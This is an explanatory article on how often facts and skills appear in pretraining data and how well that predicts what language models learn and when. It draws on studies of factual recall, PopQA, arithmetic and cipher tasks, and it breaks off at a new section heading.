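# Training-data frequency as a predictor of when language models acquire facts and skills

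## What does it mean to predict learning from frequency?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, by having it predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). Through this training, the model acquires knowledge, such as the capital of France, and abilities, such as adding two numbers. The corpus covers some of these far more than others, and may contain one fact a million times and another once. Models tend to do better on what comes up often. If this tendency is regular enough, someone could count how often a fact or a kind of problem occurs in the corpus and forecast whether a model will learn it, at what stage of training, or how large the model must be.

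### Training, loss and scale

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a single prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Developers usually report the average over many tokens.

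Simple counting can predict a fair amount of text. The classical method, an n-gram model, finds every occurrence of the last few words in the corpus and calculates what share are followed by each possible next word. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus. It correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for a version limited to five-token sequences. But it was not very good at facts, such as producing the first token of a name. A fact appears in many wordings, which a neural network can pool to some degree but a table of exact strings cannot.

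Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the usual formula:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is a floor that no model gets below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experimental results. The exponent α sets how fast the middle term of the error shrinks as models grow. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters would about halve that term.

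The formula describes the average loss over all the text, so it doesn't show when a model learns a particular fact. A model can learn a fact that takes up one token in a billion without any visible change in its loss. How often a fact appears in the training data may predict when the model learns it.

### Facts, skills and the long tail

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example (Paris, IsCapitalOf, France). A skill is a procedure that works on inputs the model has not seen before, so a test of it has to rule out memorisation. Huang and colleagues tested a skill using modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They created 10,000 problems, put half into the training data and kept the other half for the test. A model that does well only on the first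 half has memorised examples. Researchers who study image models use the term "concepts" for the objects, scenes or actions that a picture can show.

Frequency (f) is the share of the corpus that carries a given fact, task or concept. Its effect on the model comes through the number of exposures, which is frequency multiplied by the amount of data seen. A fact stated once per billion tokens has f = 10⁻⁹, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets 15,000 exposures to it. A tenth of the way through that training run, the model has had 1,500 exposures, though the frequency is the same. A fact a thousand times rarer gets 15 exposures in the whole run. We can expect frequency to matter because, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains, the average push that training gives the parameters towards a fact is proportional to the fact's share of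 the corpus.

Those shares are lopsided. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common item has a frequency roughly proportional to k raised to a negative power. With a power of −1, which is close to the truth for English words, the second item is half as common as the first and the thousandth is a thousandth as common. If a million items obey this rule exactly, the top thousand account for 52% of all occurrences. The other 999,000, each of which appears only rarely, form the long tail. Badhe and colleagues report that web text approximately follows such a curve, though there is no agreed definition of where the tail begins. Captioned images show a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched several image collections for concepts from standard tests and found more than two thirds of them at almost negligible frequencies.

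Most of what a model could know appears only a few times in its training data, so a small error in the count makes a large difference to the prediction.

### How to count

The facts in a corpus are not labeled, so researchers use proxy counts to estimate how often each fact appears. Different kinds of proxy produce different errors.

The most literal way to measure frequency is exact search, which counts the occurrences of a string of words. Liu and colleagues made this practical for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens by using a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase sit side by side in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. A count takes about 20 milliseconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

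A string search counts the string exactly, but that count can be far too high or too low for the thing the string names. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *LMEnt*, using software to tag every mention of an entity (a person, place, team or other named thing) in English Wikipedia. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or just "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city and the animal. When they retrieved many passages per entity, a search on the official name was right 84% of the time, and a search that ignored capitals and added known nicknames was right only 27% of the time, compared with over 97% for their tags. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes smaller problems with the tool that Liu and colleagues built. A capital letter or a leading space changes the count, and the tool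 can find two terms together only within a window of 1,000 tokens.

**Co-occurring entities.** The better-known method for facts counts documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counts documents that name both Dante and Florence. Many of these documents say nothing about his birth. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents, one for each of 300 questions, and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information, so the method overcounts by a wide margin. It also misses any entity that the entity-recognition software misses, and it counts a document only once even if the document repeats the fact. It still predicts accuracy better than counting either entity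 alone, because those counts stopped tracking accuracy for questions where the two entities rarely occur together.

The same study found that document counts from five text corpora ranked questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). Forecasters can therefore use an open corpus as at least a rough substitute for one that a company keeps private.

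Views of an entity's Wikipedia page are easy to collect and require no access to the training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) therefore used them to build a set of 14,000 questions about entities from famous to obscure. But page views measure interest in an entity, not how often a particular fact about it appears in the training data, which may contain plenty of text about a person without ever naming their father. Page views also track training-data counts poorly for the rarest entities, where a good proxy matters most. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the full 7.4-trillion-token corpus of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The rank correlation between page views and these counts was about 0.76 overall and about 0.10 among the rarest entities.

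Some of that drop is a statistical artefact, because correlations shrink within any narrow range and sampling only very rare and very common entities raises the overall figure. The artefact doesn't explain the whole drop, since on the same rare entities, the models' own judgements of which of two was more popular correlated with the true counts at about 0.3. Having many links doesn't guarantee that an entity is common in text either. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that ESPN and Dell Technologies, both densely connected in a database of facts, each appeared once in a sample of 100 million tokens of Wikipedia.

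**Image tagging.** Images cannot be searched as text, so Udandarao and colleagues searched the captions for each concept, ran a separate tagging model over the images, and counted a pair only when both showed the concept. They checked both because caption and image often don't match. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the two had no concept in common. The tagger was set to avoid false hits, so it missed some real ones, which lowers the counts. Words with several meanings, such as "watch" or "bear", raise them. Counts of zero are especially doubtful. In the largest collection used for recognition tests, models did about as well on concepts with a count of zero as on concepts with counts of one to ten, which would be odd if the zeros were all real.

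The remaining method is **injection**, in which researchers invent facts and add them to the training data themselves, so they know the number of exposures exactly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about things like the fortieth government of Mars and fed them to a partly trained model at fixed intervals. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 2,048 invented facts and includes a control in which models that receive no injections score at about chance. Huang and colleagues did the same for skills, because a natural task such as comparing two numbers takes too many surface forms to count. The method's weakness is that real facts appear among related text that may help a model learn them, while an invented company has no such text around it.

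### Three predictions that sound alike

The statement that frequency predicts learning can mean any of the following:

- A finished model answers questions about frequent items better than questions about rare ones.
- Within one training run, a model learns frequent items earlier than rare ones.
- Among models trained on the same data, small ones learn only the frequent items, and the rare ones need a larger model.

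Kandpal and colleagues mainly tested finished models, and most of the early evidence comes from such tests. This evidence does not justify claims about timing or size.

To establish the order in which a model learned facts, one has to test copies saved during training, because different orders can produce the same final score. Suppose a finished model gets 60% of common facts right and 20% of rare ones. It may have learned the common facts first, or it may have learned both kinds at the same pace and then forgotten most of the rare ones because they appeared too seldom. Models do forget facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested a model every 20,000 steps and found that it lost some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in that interval and gained some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

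Frequency could predict accuracy at every model size without predicting the size at which models learn rare facts. This would happen if larger models gained the same number of points on common and rare facts. A small model might also miss rare facts only because it has seen them too few times, and catch up with longer training. Huang and colleagues separate what a small model could still learn from more data from what it would miss even with unlimited data. The latter implies a threshold frequency below which a model of a given size fails to learn a fact however long it trains. Testing for this threshold requires models of several sizes trained on the same data.

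Comparisons between released models are of limited use because their makers change the data and the training recipe along with the size. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. The families evidently differ in something besides size and frequency that affects recall.

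All three predictions are also about averages. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding and removing training documents relevant to particular facts had a consistent effect on learning, but models still failed to learn some facts after the additions and still knew some after the removals.

### When has a model acquired something?

Acquisition is the point, in training time or model size, after which a model passes a stated test, so it depends on the test chosen. Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on invented facts and tested each fact in two ways, by asking the model to produce the answer and by asking it whether a proposed answer was right. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a period in between, a model could confirm a fact well above chance but almost never state it. The training loss did not show this gap and could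 fall steadily throughout.

Whether a model counts as having acquired a fact also depends on how the test is worded. Chang and colleagues distinguished three depths of acquisition: completing a sentence exactly as it appeared in the training text, completing a paraphrase of it, and combining several sentences to infer something the text did not state outright. They tracked the probability of the right answer, which changes slightly with each exposure, whereas a right-or-wrong score might stay flat for a long time and then jump.

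A correct answer can also come from a guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that models often guess a person's nationality from the name, and tend to answer "red" when asked about a colour. An obscure fact of this type can look learned even if it never appeared in the training data, which makes frequency seem to matter less than it does. Models also forget, so researchers must decide whether passing a test once is enough to count a fact as learned. Gottesman and colleagues counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and as forgotten if the model then failed at the next checkpoint. A stricter rule, requiring the model to keep passing until the end of training, would count many of the same facts as learned later and some as never learned.

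## How closely does factual recall follow frequency?

Researchers can compare what a model knows with what its training text contained only if the model's makers published that text. In 2022 the largest such models belonged to the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, ranged from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. GPT-Neo, from the research group EleutherAI, ranged from 125 million to 20 billion. Kandpal and colleagues tested both families, and later work on rare facts usually starts from their results.

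### Counting documents and scoring answers

The researchers first ran entity-linking software over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training corpora of both model families. The software gives each entity a single identifier, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. The researchers then listed the documents in which each entity appears.

They then took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA (quiz questions) and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). For each question, they identified the answer entity and the entity in the question that appeared with it in the most documents. They used that number of documents as the question's count, which their manual check showed was a rough measure. They dropped every question with a count of zero because the software had probably missed something, so the results don't cover facts absent from the corpus.

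Finally, the models answered the questions from memory. Each prompt contained only four worked examples and the test question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

BLOOM-176B answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant training documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On average, accuracy rose ten points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the relation is log-linear, adding 90 documents about a fact that has 10 improves accuracy as much as adding 9,000 about a fact that has 1,000. Accuracy correlated strongly with the number of relevant documents in every model, and the trends on Natural Questions were similar, though accuracy was lower.

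Models still got some questions wrong when there were many relevant documents. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M, so the smaller model must have answered fewer than a quarter correctly.

In this study, counts of the question entity or the answer entity alone stopped predicting accuracy when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. This is probably because single-entity counts predict accuracy indirectly, since an entity mentioned in more documents usually shares more of them with the other entity. For example, the more documents mention Florence, the more are likely to mention Dante too, so Florence's count helps predict whether a model knows where Dante was born, but not where a minor sculptor was born if hardly any document connects him with the city. Accuracy is also low on all questions with so few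 shared documents, which makes any remaining correlation harder to detect.

### Are rare questions simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues used human accuracy to check whether questions about obscure things are harder for reasons other than frequency, such as awkward wording or vague answers. Five annotators had answered each of a set of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers scored one annotator's answer against those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the trend in models. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about rare entities more often ask for a simple fact and the Wikipedia articles to search are shorter.

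The annotators' scores show that the rare questions were clear and had findable answers, but they don't measure what people would remember, because the annotators answered by reading.

Models also followed the human pattern when they were given text to read. The researchers gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words around the answer on the correct Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions, and now decreased slightly as the document count increased. The models evidently understood the rare questions and lacked only the facts. In a more realistic test, the researchers gave the models the top three paragraphs found by BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The models again did better at every frequency, especially on rare facts, although the search worked a little less well for those.

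### What happens when the documents are taken away

These checks rule out one kind of difficulty, but something else that goes along with frequency could still be responsible. To test whether the documents cause the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They trained a second model on the same corpus after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, 100 from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on).

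The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that originally had few, where both models did badly.

This is good evidence that models get their answers to well-documented questions from documents of this kind. It is weaker evidence for the exact relation between counts and accuracy. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers therefore compared the models only on the affected questions, but a general decline would lower those scores too. A third model trained without a random 30% of the corpus would have separated the two effects. Because the overall decline was slight, it probably explains only a small part of the large loss on well-documented questions.

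The deletion also removed unrelated information, because a document that mentions two entities usually contains plenty of other facts about both, and the second model lost all of them. Every count went to zero, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a fact went from 10,000 documents to 100. We also learn almost nothing from it about facts that were rare to begin with, because the first model's accuracy on them was already so low. Experiments with invented facts are better suited to measuring how accuracy changes with the number of documents.

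### PopQA and the least popular facts

Most questions in TriviaQA concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, so it has few questions about the rarest facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which appeared within weeks of the first version of Kandpal and colleagues' study, introduced a question set called PopQA to fill that gap. The researchers sampled facts from Wikidata, a free database, and turned them into questions using one template for each of 16 types of relation, such as "Who was the director of" a given film. They used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency and tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model.

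GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 25%. The correlation between the logarithm of an entity's page views and a correct answer rose from about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for GPT-3, because most of the gain from size came on entities with over 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, accuracy was about 15% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 16% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 19% for GPT-3.

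Guessing may have inflated even those low scores. Accuracy was high at every level of popularity for questions that asked which country something is in. It was lower for questions about directors, authors and occupations, which are harder to guess, and on these the larger models depended more on popularity.

PopQA seems to contradict Kandpal and colleagues' finding that larger models do better on rare facts. In their study, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with model size, but so slowly that they extrapolated that human-level scores would require more than 10¹⁸ parameters. *When Not to Trust Language Models* attributes the difference to the popular entities in standard question sets. A fact with 90 relevant documents is rare by Kandpal and colleagues' definition but might count as fairly well known in PopQA. Page views also track real counts poorly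 for the rarest facts, which could hide an improvement.

The PopQA study also used popularity to decide when GPT-3 should retrieve a Wikipedia passage. Retrieving one for every question corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but made another 10% wrong that would otherwise have been right. In those 10%, the passage contained the answer only 14% of the time. The study therefore set a page-view threshold for each type of relation and retrieved passages only for questions below it. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Even a crude popularity count thus predicted what GPT-3 knew well enough to guide retrieval.

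### Different models trained on the same text

GPT-3 and the GPT-Neo models differed in training data as well as size. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in data by training eight small models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used four neural network architectures at two sizes each. For each fact in their test, they counted the training sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object by any of their known names. The test turns each possible answer into a full statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the model's answer is the statement to which it gives the highest probability.

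| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, facts in fewer than 1,024 sentences | Accuracy, facts in 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| Llama | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% |

Every model scored over 50 points higher on common facts than on rare ones. In all four architectures the larger model did better on rare facts, while on common facts it did better in two and worse in two. This supports a narrower claim than the one Christoph and colleagues make, which is that models differ mainly on the low-frequency facts. The eight scores are further apart on common facts (9.3 points from best to worst) than on rare ones (6.5 points). However, the overall scores imply that only about 3% of the facts were in the common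 group, so some of the variation there may be due to chance.

The researchers also fitted a curve. If x is the number of sentences that state a fact, the probability of a wrong answer is approximately

0.88 / (1 + x)^γ

The exponent γ measures how much a model gains from additional mentions. It ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model, which means that ten times as many mentions removes about 18% of the GPT-2 model's errors and about 24% of the Llama model's. For the larger Llama model, the curve gives an accuracy of 34% at 10 sentences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. It gives 12% at zero, which allows for correct guesses and for mentions that the count missed.

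The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts. It predicts 71% accuracy for facts that appear in 10,000 sentences, yet the same model scored 85% on all facts that appear in 1,024 or more. This limits the curve's use for forecasting, but it is still useful for comparing models. The researchers built one test in which 80% of the facts were rare and another in which 80% were common. Overall accuracy differed greatly between the two tests, while each model's exponent changed much less. A single score for factual knowledge therefore depends heavily on how many rare facts the test includes, and most published scores come without that information.

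### Rare facts in the models of 2026

All eight of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and current models recall far more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall with 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, which models answer without search or any other tool. In November 2025 the best accuracy was 39%, reached by Grok 4 and GPT-5. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test. The same model ranks first with 68% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

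Jackson and colleagues chose the questions for difficulty and did not count how often the answers occur in text. They also screened the questions against models from 2025, which lowered those models' scores, so some of the later rise may come from the screening. The scores show that models now recall much more specialist knowledge, but not how far recall still depends on frequency.

Popularity still matters in tests that sort questions by it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three groups by the number of recorded statements about each. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about entities in each of the two less popular groups and 47% in the group drawn from the most popular 5%. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35%, 37% and 47%, from the least to the most popular group. Llama 4 Scout recalled very little, about 9% in every group, so popularity made no difference, much as in the smallest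 GPT-Neo model.

The choice of measure can reverse the trend. As entities became more popular, GPT-5.4 recalled more of the facts, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, that share rose. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored longer passages written by models and found that their accuracy correlated strongly with the popularity of the entities. Smaller Llama and Qwen models were about twice as accurate on frequent entities as on rare ones, and GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level.

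In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for rare facts in web documents that a standard quality filter would discard. They kept 1,094 questions on which sources disagree and both answers have independent support. For example, Mother Teresa's birthday appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave both answers most often, and each failed outright on only 2% to 3% of the questions. Kimi K3 did best, giving both answers 52% of the time.

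The low failure rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of these facts probably appear elsewhere in the training data. Mother Teresa is well known, and a question stayed in the set only if authoritative sources supported both answers. Having two acceptable answers also makes it easier to get one right. The results within the Qwen3.5 family are more useful because they bear on the disagreement about size. The failure rate fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion, so larger models do much better, at least on facts of this kind.

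Pan and colleagues also counted the documents that supported each answer. Models failed outright less often when more documents supported the more common answer, and were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. One standard deviation more documents for the less common answer was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. As with the single-entity counts, general coverage of a topic is a poor substitute for coverage of the particular claim. The counts come from a public corpus that may differ from what any of these models trained on, so the result is only a correlation.

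**Stored but hard to recall.** A wrong answer can mean that a model never learned a fact, or that it learned the fact but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and asked it to supply the answer. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first show, and which band played its first show at that venue). To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer all four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

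Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Multiplying these figures shows that it could directly recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones, and nearly all of that gap comes from recall rather than storage. Smaller models still lack many facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

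If this is right, many of the rare facts that a leading model gets wrong are already in its parameters. Badhe and colleagues give two reasons why the model might still fail to produce them. Common methods of generating text discard unlikely tokens, which may include the right answer, and training after pretraining can teach a model to avoid obscure questions.

The recall test is stricter than the storage test, however. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, with a passage that may narrow down the answer, but it passes the recall test only if it gets four questions right. These rules account for some of the difference between 94.5% and 63%. They are the same for rare and popular facts, so they don't directly explain why the popularity gap is so much wider in recall. But nearly every fact passes the storage test, which leaves little room for a gap to show there.

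Letting models reason before they answer provides better evidence that the storage test measures something real. In models built for this, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Reasoning also helped most with rare facts, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5. All of these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour when they assemble training data, so even its least-viewed pages may be better covered than most rare material.

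## Does skill at arithmetic and reasoning follow frequency?

A model can't recall a fact that its training data never stated or implied, but in arithmetic one method works for every pair of numbers. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often each number appears in the corpus. If a model's accuracy depends on how common the numbers are, it may be recalling answers instead of working them out.

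Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models. EleutherAI had trained all three on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred in it.

### The performance gap

The researchers wrote 5,000 multiplication problems and 5,000 addition problems. The first number was always below 100, and the second ran from 1 to 50. They also wrote problems about converting one unit of time into another, such as minutes into seconds. Each prompt gave up to 16 worked examples and then the problem. For each term, such as the number 24, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the problems that contained it, then ranked the terms by frequency. The performance gap is the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth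 of the terms minus that on the least frequent tenth.

The table gives results for GPT-J-6B, with gaps in percentage points. For arithmetic, frequency means how often the first number occurs. For conversions, it means how often the number occurs within a few words of the unit.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 40.9% | 73.3 |
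| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5% | 62.5 | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1% | 8.5 | 84.5% | 43.4 |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 | 100% | 0 |

A gap of 77.6 points in multiplication means the model got at least 77.6% of problems right for the ten or so most common first numbers, and at most 22.4% for the ten or so rarest. The gap was wider, at 89.9 points, when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared close to the correct answer. The wider gap would make sense if the model had memorised some of the products.

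In several tasks, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers grew as the model improved. In a harder version of multiplication, the researchers replaced the word "times" with a "#" sign, so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. When the number of examples increased from two to 16, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 11.0% and the gap grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points. The extra examples evidently helped most with frequent numbers. The smaller models also succeeded mainly on frequent numbers.

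A model that gets everything right has no accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, but frequency can almost stop mattering before then. On the very easy task of converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the model got 96.7% right with four examples. The gap was 2.9 points, though it would have been about 33 if all the errors had fallen on the rarest tenth of the numbers.

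### Are frequent numbers just easier?

Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the gap, and it may have other causes. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text. The ten most common numbers below 100 are therefore probably mostly single digits, and multiplying by 1, 2 or 10 is easy for anyone. The gap was much smaller in addition, where the size of the numbers matters less. Numbers of similar size can also differ in difficulty. GPT-J-6B scored over 20 points higher on problems starting with 24 than on those starting with 23, but 24 has small factors and 23 is prime.

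The range of frequencies was also narrow. The researchers took their numbers from the 200 most frequent in the corpus, so even the "rare" ones occurred millions of times. If frequency is the cause, it is probably the frequency of the whole equation that matters, and an equation such as 23 × 18 = 414 must be far rarer than either number alone.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in a list. They compared numbers up to 100 that are at least twice as frequent in web text as a number one or two away with those less frequent neighbours, and the two groups had the same average size. Both models counted much more accurately when the right answer was one of the frequent numbers. Across lists of every length from 1 to 100 words, GPT-4's accuracy had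 a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with its size.

This is good evidence that frequency matters apart from size, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 counts to 30 more reliably than to 29. In one of the published examples, it answered 30 for both a list of 30 letters and a list of 29. A model that defaults to a common number when uncertain will be right whenever that number is the answer.

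Frequency could also affect the calculation itself. A language model represents each token as a list of values called an embedding, which it learns during training. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered numbers' values from their embeddings almost perfectly in a range of open models. Differences in the embeddings' precision explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Rare numbers may get less precise embeddings, though this is a conjecture. If they do, even a model with a fully general method for arithmetic would do worse on them.

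### Common tasks and probable answers

The counting result is one case of a wider pattern that McCoy and colleagues predicted from how models learn. They expected a model trained to predict text to do better when the task is common in text and when the correct answer is itself probable text. They expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect.

The reasoning about answers uses Bayes' rule, which says that

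P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a task with a single right answer, such as decoding a message, the first factor on the right should determine the answer by itself, because only one output fits the input. If a model has learned the task imprecisely, several outputs will still seem possible, and the second factor then favours whichever is most common in general.

McCoy and colleagues tested both effects with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The method is the same for all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3% with each of the other shifts, including 2% with a shift of two. One, three and 13 are the most common shifts in web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people in online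 forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Frequency did not predict the order among these three, since GPT-4 did worst with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common. The researchers suggest that the kind of document may matter, because shifts of one and three appear more often in texts that explain ciphers.

Another test kept the shift cipher's shift at 13 and varied the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and 13% of improbable strings of words. Its errors often turned an odd message into a normal one. For example, when a message ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

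GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. The difficulty of sorting backwards does not seem to explain the gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which web text mentions with similar frequency. In arithmetic, GPT-4 got 33% of answers right when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none right when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

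The probability of the input had little or no effect on most of these skills, but it had a very large effect on recalling birthdays. GPT-4 scored 99% for the most-mentioned public figures and 23% for the least-mentioned. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that input probability affects a model's accuracy when the model has memorised answers case by case. If so, the large gaps in GPT-J-6B's multiplication accuracy suggest that it relied partly on memorised products.

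### Do the effects survive in newer models?

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave an early version some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The effect of task frequency almost disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words and 3% from the second letters, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

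Differences can be hard to detect when scores are this high, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When messages were less probable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter task than on the first-letter task, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. Answer probability still had a clear effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

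Leading models are much stronger now and would probably get nearly all the original tasks right. The o1 results suggest that any remaining effect will show up in problems hard enough to cause errors, or in how much reasoning a model needs.

Changing how a problem is written still greatly reduces many models' accuracy. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The study also identified the units inside each model that mattered most for each format. Models were more accurate in English when their units for English overlapped more with their units for digits (a correlation of 0.75).

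Frequency would predict roughly this order of formats, since sums in Italian words must be rare, but these figures don't separate its effect from other causes, such as how well a model knows Italian. They do show that a skill can be only partly general, since a model may handle any pair of numbers in digits and still fail when the same numbers appear as words.

### Documents that teach a procedure

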